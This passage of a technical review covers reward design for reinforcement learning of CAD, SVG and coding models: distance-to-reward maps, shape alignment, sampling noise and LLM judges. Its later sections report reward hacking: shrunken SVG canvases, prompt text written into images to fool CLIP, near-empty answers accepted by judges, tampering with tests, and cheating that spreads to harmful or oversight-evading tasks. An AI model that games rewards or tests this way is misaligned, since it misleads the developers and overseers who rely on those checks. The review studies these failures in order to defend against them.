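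How much this matters depends on the other scripts in the group. Suppose one script crashes and three others build the cube with shifts of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2. With CAD-Coder's map as the only reward, the GRPO advantages are −1.73 for the crash and 0.62, 0.59 and 0.51 for the others. Training reinforces the worst working script almost as strongly as the best, so the policy mainly learns not to crash. With IoU as the reward, the advantages are −1.65, 0.98, 0.54 and 0.14, so accuracy affects training much more. If none of the scripts crashes, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the small differences and removes most of the problem, but a system that only subtracts the mean doesn't get this correction.

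A steeper map from distance to reward separates good shapes more clearly, but it can leave poor ones with no reward. FutureCAD's line is two and a half times as steep as CAD-Coder's, and it gives zero reward to any shape with a distance above 0.2, the same as a crash. A policy that mostly produces such shapes would have no gradient towards better ones. The threshold suited FutureCAD because its distances were typically much smaller. On its harder test parts, which have features such as rounded edges, the median distance was 0.044 after supervised training and 0.031 for the finished system, which correspond to rewards of 0.78 and 0.84.

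RA-CAD's map is the flattest of the three near zero, but its policy works further from zero. RA-CAD is an agent that writes a CAD program in a compact command language, runs it, criticises the result and rewrites it, for up to five rounds. Only the final program earns a reward, which then applies to every program and critique along the way:

R = 0.1 R_F1 + 0.9 R_CD

R_CD is the exponential above, or zero if the program can't run. R_F1 measures how well the program's lines, arcs and circles match those of the reference program. It therefore rewards a little of the imitation that a geometric reward avoids, and the formula doesn't set it to zero for a program that crashes. On one of the two collections, adding reinforcement learning to the same agent loop reduced the mean distance from 0.38 to 0.29 and the invalid rate from 18.8% to 1.05%. The exponential converts those distances to scores of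 0.68 and 0.75, a usable gap.

These distances are far larger than CAD-Coder's. The tasks differ because Yan and colleagues used descriptions that leave out most dimensions, but the measurement scales may differ too. For an earlier system, Text2CAD, tested on its own collection of parts, Yan and colleagues report a mean of 0.43, while Guan and colleagues report 0.029. A threshold or a value of γ that works in one project could be useless in another. With γ = 100, for instance, the shifted cube would get 0.53 instead of 0.99.

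The ablations in these three papers vary other parts of the training but not the map from distance to reward, so the argument for matching the map to the policy's typical error rests on arithmetic rather than experiments. The arithmetic is fairly safe, and a developer can check it in minutes by plotting the distances of the supervised model's outputs against the rewards they would earn.

### Forgiving errors of position, size and orientation

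The shifted cube has exactly the right shape but is in the wrong place. Whether that should count as an error depends on the prompt. A single photograph of a part gives neither its absolute size nor its position in space, so penalising a policy for guessing these wrongly would be unfair. *CADBench* notes that general-purpose models vary widely in the direction along which they build a part, and aligns the two solids before scoring them.

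Zhai and colleagues, whose system ConCAD works from a single image, do the same inside the reward. Their alignment has three steps:

1. Centring moves each solid's centre of mass to the origin. This forgives a part in the wrong place, so the shifted cube would score 1.
2. Inertia scaling divides all coordinates by √(tr(I) / 2V), where I is the solid's moment-of-inertia tensor and V its volume. The trace of I is twice the integral of the squared distance from the centre, so the divisor is simply the root-mean-square distance of the solid's material from its centre. This forgives a part of the wrong overall size. Wrong proportions still count.
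3. Rotation lines up the principal axes of the two solids, the natural axes about which each would spin without wobbling. An axis has no preferred direction, so there are four ways to match them without turning the part into its mirror image. The reward is the best IoU among these four and the original orientation. This forgives a part built lying on its side.

Keeping the original orientation among the candidates helps with symmetric parts. All axes through the centre of a cube are equally valid, so the computed ones are arbitrary, and aligning them could rotate a correct cube out of place.

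This kind of alignment can spread a single local error over the whole shape. Suppose the target is the unit cube and the script makes it 1.2 tall. With their bases together, the two solids have an IoU of 0.83. After centring and inertia scaling, the IoU falls to 0.79, because the extra height moves the centre of mass and causes the scaling to shrink the whole part, so side faces that were exactly right no longer match.

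More seriously, alignment can leave errors unpenalised even when the policy had the information to avoid them. Joglekar and colleagues' prompt drawings show the part's three overall dimensions, but their reward normalises and aligns both solids before computing IoU. If the normalisation removes size, as ConCAD's does, a script that builds the part at half size would still get the maximum IoU score.

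*STEP-LLM* (Shi, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write STEP files, a standard text format that lists a part's faces and edges directly. Its GRPO reward uses a two-threshold line like CAD-Coder's. To avoid penalising differences in position and rotation, the system aligns the two point clouds before measuring the Chamfer distance. It brings their centres together, finds a rough rotation by matching local features, and refines the alignment by repeatedly pairing nearby points. It then divides the distance by the squared size of the target. This makes errors on large and small targets comparable, but it doesn't resize the generated part, so a part built at twice the right size still scores badly. The paper's description of the result as robust to differences in scale is therefore only partly right.

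Two other procedures use more permissive alignment in evaluation. *CADFit* searches for the shift, rotation and scale that minimize the Chamfer distance. *VideoCAD* (2025) also rescales, then tries all 48 ways of reordering and flipping the principal axes and keeps the best. Half of those 48 are reflections. *VideoCAD* describes the final transformation as a rotation, but if the search includes reflections, a left-hand bracket would get a perfect score against a right-hand target. ConCAD's four rotations exclude this, which is safer for a reward because the two brackets are different parts.

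*CADENA* instead scores every part in a fixed frame. Its task is to recover a program from a 3D mesh, which already contains the correct size and position, so a program that gets either wrong has not reproduced the part. This stricter rule lowers cadrille's average IoU from 92.9% to 89.7% on DeepCAD, a standard collection of simple parts, and from 67.0% to 66.2% on MCB. The drop on DeepCAD is large relative to the differences between systems, since all six in the comparison score between 89.7% and 96.1%.

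A reasonable rule is to disregard only the differences that the prompt leaves open. ConCAD's alignment therefore suits a single image, and *CADENA*'s fixed frame suits a mesh. For a dimensioned drawing, the scoring should disregard position but not size.

### Noise from random sampling

Both measures usually rely on random points, so scoring the same solid twice gives two slightly different numbers. Zhai and colleagues estimate IoU in the reward by scattering 8,192 points in a box around the two solids. They divide the number inside both by the number inside at least one. If M points fall inside at least one solid, the standard error is about

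√( IoU × (1 − IoU) / M )

At an IoU of 0.82, this is 0.004 when the solids fill the box and 0.007 when they fill a third of it. Values this small are negligible in a test result averaged over thousands of parts, but they can matter far more within a single training group.

Suppose all four scripts in a group build equally good parts with a true IoU of 0.82, and the estimates come out as 0.823, 0.818, 0.826 and 0.813. The standard deviation is 0.005, and dividing by it gives advantages of 0.61, −0.40, 1.21 and −1.41. These are about as large as in the earlier worked example, where two scripts crashed and one was a close match, but here they come entirely from noise in the estimates. Without the division, the largest advantage would be 0.007 in size, and the group would barely affect the policy.

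Like the random test errors discussed earlier, this noise mostly just slows learning. But the share of groups it affects grows as training succeeds, because a good policy produces more groups in which every script is equally good. ConCAD is partly protected because its reward also includes a term computed from the code, so the noise dominates only when the scripts tie on that term as well. Zhai and colleagues also filtered their DeepCAD training parts to remove trivial shapes on which every script would score alike. Sampling more points reduces the noise slowly, since halving the error takes four times as many. Computing the intersection exactly removes the noise. Zhai and colleagues do this for their test results but not for the reward, while *CADENA* computes its IoU reward directly on the meshes.

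Chamfer distance has a different kind of noise, because random sampling makes it too large on average. Two sets of points sampled separately from the same surface won't coincide, so even a perfect copy has a distance above zero. For N points on each copy of a smooth surface of area S, the expected distance is about 2S / (πN). For the unit cube with 8,192 points, that is 0.0005. A perfect cube would need about 380,000 points to fall below 0.00001, CAD-Coder's threshold for full reward. The loss of reward is tiny, but the threshold has little practical meaning for a part of that size.

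*CADENA*'s results show how much of a published figure can be this sampling floor. It reports median Chamfer distances, in thousandths, with 8,192 points and with 30,000. On DeepCAD, its own system's median falls from 0.15 to 0.042 with the larger sample. That is a factor of 3.6, and pure sampling error would fall by a factor of 3.7, so nearly all of the 0.15 is due to the number of points. With 8,192 points, all the compared systems have DeepCAD medians between 0.15 and 0.18, so their ranking is weak evidence of which one builds better parts. The floor matters less on harder collections. On MCB, the same system's median falls from 0.22 to 0.093 with the larger sample, while cadrille's only falls from 0.85 to 0.72.

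### Which measure to train on

The best evidence on this question is a controlled comparison in the November 2026 version of *CADENA*, whose policy writes a CAD program one operation at a time. The experiment varied only the reward, comparing IoU, a precision-recall reward and a surface-matching score.

The precision-recall reward samples 20,000 points each from the generated and target surfaces. Precision is the share of generated points within a tolerance of the target, and recall is the share of target points within the same tolerance of the generated shape. Extra material lowers precision and missing material lowers recall. The reward takes a weighted average of precision and recall at each of two tolerances, 0.25% and 0.5% of the part's longest side, then combines the two averages with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. One run weighted precision and recall equally, and another gave precision 90%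 of the weight.

The evaluation used 1,000 parts sampled from each of three collections: DeepCAD, Fusion 360 (also mostly simple parts) and MCB. Mean IoU, in percent, was as follows.

| Training | DeepCAD | Fusion 360 | MCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 91.9 | 88.0 | 84.7 |
| IoU reward | 96.2 | 93.2 | 91.4 |
| Precision-recall, equal weights | 94.7 | 91.1 | 90.0 |
| Precision-recall, 90% precision | 95.5 | 93.0 | 92.4 |

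All three rewards worked, and the differences between them are probably too small to interpret. In the same experiment, a run that added a KL penalty to the IoU reward scored 93.4 on the MCB sample, two points above the run without it, but the two scored 88.2 and 88.3 on the full MCB test set. Nobody repeated the precision-recall runs on the full sets. On all three samples, the precision-recall runs had fewer invalid outputs than IoU, at most 0.7% compared with up to 3.1%, but this could also be chance.

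The surface-matching score, the Generalized Match Score (GMS), is *CADENA*'s answer to the prism problem. It samples 8,192 points on each surface and records the direction in which the surface faces at each one, the normal. A point matches if some point on the other surface is within a distance τ and its normal differs by no more than an angle α. Precision and recall are the matched shares of the two sets, and g(τ, α) is their harmonic mean. The score averages this over a range of angles:

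GMS = (100 / 25°) ∫ g(0.05, α) dα, with α from 0° to 25°

The distances are for a part scaled to fit a unit cube. The faces of the 24-sided prism differ in direction from the cylinder's surface by up to 7.5°, so part of the prism fails to match under strict angle tolerances, which lowers its score. GMS also works on open meshes. When used for testing, it separates systems that score similarly on older measures, at least on real mechanical parts.

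It failed as a reward. Two runs started from the same partly trained model, one rewarded with IoU and the other with GMS. These are the results on the 1,000 MCB parts, with median Chamfer distance in thousandths.

| Model | IoU | Median Chamfer distance | GMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.803 | 0.149 | 68.6 |
| After training on IoU | 0.875 | 0.122 | 70.3 |
| After training on GMS | 0.759 | 0.304 | 72.9 |

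Training on GMS raised GMS the most but made the shapes worse. The Chamfer distance doubled, and since part of the starting figure is sampling floor, the underlying error must have more than doubled. On the other two samples the shapes worsened less, with IoU falling from 0.911 to 0.898 on DeepCAD and from 0.853 to 0.843 on Fusion 360.

A likely reason is the distance tolerance. At τ = 0.05, a surface can be out of place by several percent of the part's size and still match. A cube shifted by 0.03 keeps a GMS close to 100, while its IoU falls to 0.94. The score therefore rewards correct surface directions but gives almost no incentive to place the surfaces precisely. The precision-recall reward also counts matching points, but with tolerances ten to twenty times tighter, and it improved IoU on every sample. If this explanation is right, GMS might be a usable reward with a tighter tolerance.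 It would also need many more sampled points, because they are currently about 0.05 apart. *CADENA* doesn't report such a run.

Each result in this comparison appears to come from one training run, and all the averages leave out invalid outputs, so each model's figures cover a slightly different set of parts. The MCB sample is also much easier than the collection it came from, since the fully supervised model averages an IoU of 0.85 on the sample and 0.75 on the full test set. Even so, the results for the two rewards differ by 0.116 IoU on this sample, several times the KL difference that turned out to be noise. *CADENA*'s final system trains on IoU and uses GMS only for evaluation.

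## What do external evaluators add, and when can their scores be trusted?

A solid can overlap its target almost perfectly and still fail the request. For example, four 5 mm screw holes remove only 1.3% of the volume of a 100 × 60 × 10 mm mounting plate, so a script that leaves them out still has an IoU of 0.987. An external evaluator, a separate model or perceptual measure whose score enters the reward, could penalise the omission much more heavily.

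Evaluators can also help where the usual measurements are unavailable or slow. A request for "a small shelf bracket" has many good answers, so there is no single target shape to compare with. Tests for large software projects take a long time to run, and *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes test execution as an important bottleneck in training coding agents.

### A language model that reads the code

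In CAD-RL, GPT-4o compares the generated script with the request and returns a score. Niu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to deduct heavily for two of the errors their model still made after supervised training. One is a misaligned reference frame, such as a hole placed on the side of a plate instead of the top. The other is a misassigned parameter, such as a width used as a thickness. Swapping the main dimensions already lowers IoU, so the deductions probably matter most for small features.

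The ablation never removes the evaluator, so it's unclear how much the evaluator helped. There are also reasons to doubt GPT-4o's scores. When Niu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write the scripts from everyday descriptions, only 73% ran and mean IoU was 47%. Their own policy reached 95% and 64% before reinforcement learning. GPT-4o was clearly worse at writing CAD scripts than the policy it scored, though checking a script may be easier than writing one. GPT-4o also helped to rewrite the prompts and correct the reference scripts in the training data, so a systematic misreading could affect both the data and the score.

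### Comparing pictures

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReCAD*, compare images of the generated and target solids. DINOv2, a vision model, turns each image into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity s between the two lists measures how alike the images are. The reward is

R = λ₁ min(IoU_best, φ(s)) + λ₂ R_f

φ(s) = max(0, (s − 0.55) / 0.45)

IoU_best is the overlap under the best alignment, and R_f rewards answers in the required format. The function φ maps any similarity up to 0.55 to 0 and rescales higher values to the full range, so a similarity of 0.91 becomes 0.8.

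Taking the minimum prevents a high score from offsetting a low one. If the plate without holes has an image similarity of 0.82, which φ maps to 0.6, the minimum is 0.6, whereas an average with the IoU would be 0.79. The minimum also helps when the image score is the higher one, because a picture doesn't show an internal cavity but IoU registers at least some of the error. The drawback is that improving only the higher score brings no gain.

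ReCAD's published reward weights, 0.1 for geometry and 0.9 for format, may well be printed the wrong way round. As printed, they would give a perfect but badly formatted part 0.1 and a useless but well-formatted one 0.9. ReCAD uses reference code to give the policy extra help on prompts where its best attempt scores below 0.8. With the printed weights, almost no prompt would qualify for this help, because any well-formatted attempt would score at least 0.9. Yet removing the help raised the mean Chamfer distance from 72 to 87 thousandths, which suggests that many prompts did qualify.

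Li and colleagues don't test the image term separately either. The term needs a picture of the target, so it doesn't solve the problem of missing references. They left abstract descriptions out of reinforcement learning because one description can fit many valid shapes, which leaves no single target to compare against.

Image scores are a more natural fit for code that draws pictures. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *RefineSVG*, train a model to reproduce an image as SVG, a text format that describes drawings. The model writes a draft, receives a rendering with the errors highlighted, and corrects the draft once. The final drawing earns

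R = 0.3 exp(−3 MSE) + 0.5 R_sem + 0.2 R_eff

MSE is the mean squared difference between pixels. Used alone, it would penalize a small shift that a viewer would hardly notice. R_sem is the DINOv2 similarity, set to zero below 0.3. R_eff is 1 for code up to 1.5 times as long as the reference and falls smoothly to 0 at three times its length, which discourages the policy from adding redundant shapes.

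If the code is missing or doesn't render, the reward is always −0.5. If the drawing renders but the answer breaks the required format, the reward drops by 0.3. A crash therefore scores below any drawing. Among drawings that render, a good score on one term can make up for a poor score on another. A short drawing with an MSE of 0.4 and a similarity below 0.3 still earns about 0.29, mostly for brevity.

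Compared with supervised training alone, the full 7-billion-parameter system cut MSE from 0.41 to 0.06 and raised DINOv2 similarity from 0.77 to 0.92. The reward includes both measures, so some improvement was likely. The rise in structural similarity (SSIM) from 0.41 to 0.71 is more convincing because the reward doesn't include that image measure. A version with reinforcement learning but no correction step reached a DINOv2 similarity of 0.88, so the reward probably accounts for most of the gain. Liu and colleagues don't separate the effects of the reward's three terms.

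### Learned evaluators of code

A coding agent may take dozens of steps to fix a bug, but the tests show only whether the final result passes. *FLARE* (2026) adds a score for the steps. Its evaluator is a 4-billion-parameter language model that labels each step as safe, a trivial error or a critical error, and explains what went wrong.

The training labels come from both failed and successful runs. For failed runs, a diagnostic system works backwards from the failing tests and the reference fix to the steps that caused the failure. It then rewrites each explanation to use only evidence available at that step. For successful runs, the system inserts an error, lets the agent continue from that point several times, and labels the error critical if the agent seldom recovers.

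Safe steps earn positive rewards and errors earn negative ones, with larger penalties for error types that often precede failure and for repeated errors. The reward for the run is the average over all steps plus the test result, which is 0 or 1. Every token in the run then gets the same advantage. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with this reward and with the test result alone.

| Benchmark | Test result only | With *FLARE*'s step scores |
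|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 57.40 | 60.20 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 27.63 | 31.60 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 42.00 | 44.67 |
| SWE-Compass | 24.05 | 28.50 |
| Average | 37.77 | 41.24 |

This is better evidence than the CAD papers offer, because only the reward differs between the two runs. The gain on SWE-bench Verified could be chance if taken on its own, since each score on its 500 tasks has a standard error of about two points, but scores rose on all four benchmarks. The evaluator doesn't have to be very accurate to help. Its scores rank a random successful run above a random failed one 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

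Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) go further in *RM -RF* and try to replace execution with a model's predictions. The model reads a source file, its existing tests and a proposed new unit test, then predicts whether the new test will run, whether it will exercise more of the code, and whether it will catch more deliberately inserted bugs. A 22-billion-parameter version made its predictions in under three hours, while building and running everything took several days.

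The model's accuracy is modest. The best version's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, averaged 0.69 on validation data. On a separate set of newer projects, with tests written by other models, its F1 scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.71. The overall totals make the predictions look more accurate than they are. The model predicted that 33% of GPT-5's tests were useful, close to the 36% found by running them. But it predicted 41% for Go, when the true figure was 67%, and 27% for Java, when the true figure was 7%. Only 8% of Gemini-2.5-Flash's tests were useful, the lowest share among six models, but the model predicted 27%, which tied it for third place. Bruches and colleagues haven't used the model as a reward, and a policy could quickly learn to exploit errors this large.

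### What happens when a policy trains on the scores

An evaluator can be good at picking the best answer and still be a bad reward. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) compared two evaluators of coding agents. Choosing the top-scored attempt for each task raised the success rate by 4.7 points with the first evaluator and 4.5 with the second. When the evaluators were used as rewards, training improved smoothly with the first but collapsed with the second.

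Selection depends only on which attempt scores highest, but reinforcement learning uses every score in the group. Across all attempts, the second evaluator was worse at separating successes from failures. It was also about three times worse calibrated, meaning its scores were further from the actual chance of success. After working on both properties, Shum and colleagues report a success rate on SWE-bench Verified three points higher than training with execution feedback alone achieved.

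The clearest warning comes from *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026). Wang trained small policies on school mathematics problems, with judges that saw each problem and solution but not the right answer. The table shows what happened to a 1.5-billion-parameter policy over 150 steps.

| Source of the reward | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-billion-parameter judge | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
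| 3-billion-parameter judge | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| The right answers | – | 61% → 65% |

Better judges limited the damage but didn't produce a detectable improvement. Training on the right answers, however, produced a gain of 5.4 points on a larger set of 500 problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6). The policy trained with a judge had learned to write convincing solutions. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted one in which every step is right except the last, which adds 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. Running a program easily catches such errors, which is a good reason to check correctness by execution wherever possible. The models were small, though, and stronger judges might do better.

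Some judges accept answers with no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed into answers of under 30 tokens, such as "Solution". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept rewarding them even though it had the reference answer to compare with. On one set of questions, it accepted the bare phrase "Thought process:" 67% of the time, compared with 29% for GPT-4o and 0.5% for Claude 4.

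Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote, didn't reliably help. Training on counterexamples did. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the opening sentence of each, labelled them all wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge almost never accepted empty answers, and its agreement with human graders was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.)

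Judges agree with people less on vaguer qualities. In *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (2026), an older judge, GPT-4-turbo, rated code quality alongside a human. Kappa was 0.61 when scores within three points counted as agreement, but 0.30 when they had to be within one. Rough agreement is of little use in GRPO, where the scripts in a group may differ by a single point. Agreement also varies with the question. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that judges agreed strongly with people on simple checks of coding agents, such as which files an agent read, but struggled to decide whether an agent had followed its instructions over a long log. Judges also apply standards nobody asked for. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that judges rejected some correct code as inefficient.

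The wording of the judge's instructions also affects the trained policy, in ways that the judge's accuracy doesn't predict. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions with judges that gave either true-or-false verdicts or ratings from 0 to 10. The stronger judge's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts on the medical questions, but they produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons across both fields. Ratings leave fewer ties, so more groups have reward differences to learn from. Asking for the verdict before the critique gave the best policy in 12 of 16 settings. Many of these differences are about the size of the variation between runs, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single comparison.

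Rewriting an LLM judge's instructions is a weak defence against exploitation. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automated optimiser raised its score from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating phrases that the judge favoured. Six rounds of prompt revision, checked against 54 expert-labelled repositories, failed to make a separate judge of code quality reliable.

Policies also change during training, so a judge that was accurate at the start may later score answers unlike any it was checked on. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) measured this by recording whether each of the 25,600 answers in each run was correct. Its calibrated judge stayed slightly underconfident throughout, with an average reward that never exceeded the policy's accuracy. The average gap between the judge's confidence and the policy's accuracy was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a simpler judge built on the same model.

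Letting the judge reason may also help. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), judges that didn't reason led to severe reward hacking, while policies trained with reasoning judges also earned increasingly high scores from a much larger model. But that model is a judge too, so it may share the reasoning judges' weaknesses. Another option is to keep retraining the evaluator on the policy's latest outputs. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, covers one system that does this but still describes robustness under sustained training as an open problem.

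Average scores can miss damage to a narrow category. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) studied a judge that wrongly rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The trained model then refused to answer 98% of new questions of this kind. When Yue and Vance prevented it from answering "I don't know", it got 94% of them right. A CAD judge that misread one operation, such as a loft between two outlines, could plausibly teach a policy to avoid that operation everywhere, and the average score might barely change.

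### Should the evaluator count only after the program runs?

CAD-RL's gate keeps GPT-4o's score from rewarding code that looks plausible but crashes. It also blocks empty answers, such as the word "Solution", because they aren't working scripts, and it can save money because crashed scripts don't need to be sent to the evaluator. The gate doesn't catch a script that runs but only looks right, such as one whose comments describe holes it never cuts.

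A stricter gate requires the program to be correct. Masud and colleagues recommend this where possible and describe Posterior-GRPO, which rewards good reasoning only if it leads to correct code. The evaluator can then change how correct programs rank against each other but can't rank a wrong one above them. For requirements that tests don't cover, a developer can write additional checks. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) found that adding such checks to a judge's scores made rewards much more reliable on requirements that code can verify, although the trained model improved only modestly on average.

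A gate's drawback is that it discards the evaluator's score when there is no other signal. Suppose all four scripts in a group crash and the evaluator gives them 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The policy learns nothing from them with the gate, but without it their GRPO advantages are 1.21, 0.73, −0.73 and −1.21. Those advantages are useful if the first script is one typo away from working, and harmful if it only looks that way. The gate discarded few scores in CAD-RL, since nearly all its scripts already ran before reinforcement learning. It would discard many more for a policy whose scripts mostly crash.

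*FLARE* has no gate, so failed runs also receive step scores. A failed run can outrank a successful one only if its average step score is more than 1 point higher, and a developer could prevent this by limiting the range of those scores to 1 point. In groups where every run fails, the policy would learn from the evaluator alone, and the limit wouldn't reduce the evaluator's influence because dividing by the standard deviation would undo it.

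## How do models raise the reward without doing the task?

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task the reward was meant to measure. NIST, the US standards agency, describes models converging on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. The problem is older than language models. Anthropic, an AI company, gives the example of a boat-racing game in which a trained system collected points from checkpoints instead of finishing the race.

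A model can learn to exploit the reward without any intention to cheat, because training samples many outputs and reinforces whatever scores above its group's average. In *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 drawings for each of 32 images at every step, or about a million drawings over 500 steps. If one drawing in 100,000 exploits the reward, a run of that size will contain about ten exploits. Suppose one of them scores 0.9 while the other 63 drawings in its group score 0.3. Subtracting the group's mean gives the exploit an advantage of 0.59 and each of the others −0.01. The update makes the exploit more likely, so later groups contain more of it.

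### Three failures in drawing code

Rodriguez and colleagues trained models to reproduce an image as SVG code. Their system renders each rollout and adds up weighted scores of three kinds:

- The pixel score rescales both images to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then subtracts the mean squared difference from 1. This works out as 2ρ − 1, where ρ is the correlation between the two images, with a floor of −1. A second version compares only the edges.
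- The content score is 1 − 2d, where d comes from DreamSim, a model of how similar two images look to people. The paper calls d a similarity, but the formula rewards good matches only if d is a distance.
- The length score is 1 − (max(0, L − L_ref/2) / L_ref)², where L is the drawing's length in tokens and L_ref is the reference's. It also has a floor of −1.

Some of their models draw from a text prompt instead of a target image. The reward for these models uses both CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches a caption, and a vision-language model as judge.

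The first failure came from letting the policy control the resolution at which images were compared. An SVG file declares the size of its own canvas, and the scoring system used that size to set the resolution. The policy learned to declare a tiny canvas. The system then shrank the target image to match, which removed most of the detail from both images and made them look alike. Rodriguez and colleagues fixed this by rendering every output at the target's size and proportions.

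The second failure came from the length score. Drawings kept getting shorter until training collapsed and the outputs became unusable. A drawing as long as the reference gets 0.75 on this score, and a drawing half as long gets 1. Rodriguez and colleagues' formula is flat below half length, so even an empty file gets 1, although they say the score kept encouraging shorter drawings below that point. The score therefore rewards shortening a drawing to half the reference length, and beyond that only the image scores can penalize further shortening.

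One attempted fix gave a reward of −1 to any drawing under half the reference length. A more stable fix was to start the length score's weight at 0.1 and raise it gradually. At the starting weight, cutting a drawing from full to half length raises the reward by only 0.025. GACO-CAD, the image-to-CAD system described earlier, also phases in its length term.

The third failure was in the evaluator. Policies that generate drawings from a prompt learned to write the prompt as text inside the picture, which raised the CLIP score because CLIP responds to written words. Rodriguez and colleagues now remove such text before rendering, and they added a judge based on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to the reward. Removing the text means that a drawing of a shop sign may get no credit for lettering the prompt asked for.

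Rodriguez and colleagues don't report how often each failure occurred, or compare runs with and without each fix. The canvas fix is still convincing because it removes the policy's control over the measurement. The other two fixes lower the reward the policy gets from the exploit, and it's harder to know whether they are enough.

### Errors that a geometric score barely registers

In CAD, the suspected failures come mostly from limits on what the metric can detect. Guan and colleagues say that sparse point sampling "may induce" reward hacking on thin parts and internal cavities.

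Sampling more points wouldn't be enough to fix this, because CAD-Coder's mapping from distance to reward is so flat that these errors barely lower the reward even when the surfaces are measured exactly. In the earlier examples, the cube missing its cavity gets a geometric reward of 0.98, and the displaced thin plate gets 0.999.

It's unclear whether this is hacking, because Guan and colleagues show examples of failures from the finished system but don't count such failures before and after reinforcement learning. The policy may have drifted towards errors that the reward doesn't penalize, or it may never have learned to build these features.

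Zhai and colleagues warn in *ConCAD* that if the reward depends only on whether a script runs, the policy can settle on something trivial, such as a plain cube. The prediction is reasonable, but their ablation has no execution-only run to test it. The closest evidence comes from ordinary code, in the fixed-string programs of the *Agnostics* experiment.

The ablation contains a milder case. One of ConCAD's reward terms compares the script's text with the reference script, using pattern matching to look for features such as mirroring and matching proportions. The table shows the results of training with different combinations of reward terms. G-CSR is the share of geometric relations in the target, such as two holes sharing an axis, that also hold in the generated solid.

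| Reward, in addition to execution | IoU | G-CSR |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.717 | 0.903 |
| IoU | 0.700 | 0.897 |
| Code patterns | 0.654 | 0.908 |
| G-CSR and IoU | 0.702 | 0.910 |
| Code patterns and IoU | 0.734 | 0.913 |

Rewarding code patterns without IoU made the shapes noticeably worse. Some of the drop may be noise, since even the run rewarded for IoU lost a little overlap. But a drop makes sense, because a script can contain all the right operations and still apply them in the wrong places.

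The full reward still has a version of this weakness. Its weights are 0.1 for running, 0.3 for code patterns and 1.0 for IoU, and the pattern score counts even if the script crashes. A crashed script that matches every pattern therefore gets 0.3, more than the 0.25 for a working script that has an IoU of 0.15 and matches no patterns.

### Tests that wrong programs can pass

Faulty tests sometimes reward wrong programs by accident. Reward hacking begins when the policy learns to produce such programs or to interfere with the tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives agents tasks with three kinds of shortcut: skipping verification steps, inferring answers from information left near the task, and tampering with the evaluation functions. The first two exploit gaps in what the checks cover, while tampering is possible only if the agent can access the scorer.

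Gaps in test coverage are common in real training data. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 runs from the data used to fine-tune SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding agent. In 19.4% of them, the agent's fix passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference fix on a case the bug report describes. A policy trained on the same tests would get full reward for these fixes, whether or not they were deliberate exploits.

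Habits learned this way can carry over to other tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models in an environment designed to let reward hacking emerge, then tested them on HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's hacking rate rose from 4% before any training to 41% after reinforcement learning, and a general-purpose model of the same size went from 3% to 38%. Both models also had supervised training before reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning wasn't responsible for the whole increase. Its effect is clearer in Qwen3-8B, whose rate rose from 3% after the supervised stage to 17% after reinforcement learning.

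Reward hacking can also lead to more harmful behaviour. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, a forum post, describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1 to cheat on tasks where cheating did only minor harm. Its rate of cheating on tasks where this required significant harm then rose from 28% to 78%. In a second version, trained to cheat only on tasks without oversight, cheating that required evading oversight rose from 23% to 50%. Both versions learned from examples of cheating, so the results show how cheating spreads once a model has learned it, but are weaker evidence of how often reinforcement learning produces it. *Auditing Reward Hackability* cites other work in which hacking learned in production coding environments led to broader misalignment.

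Cheating can spread without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. The effect lasted into a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

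### How often current models cheat

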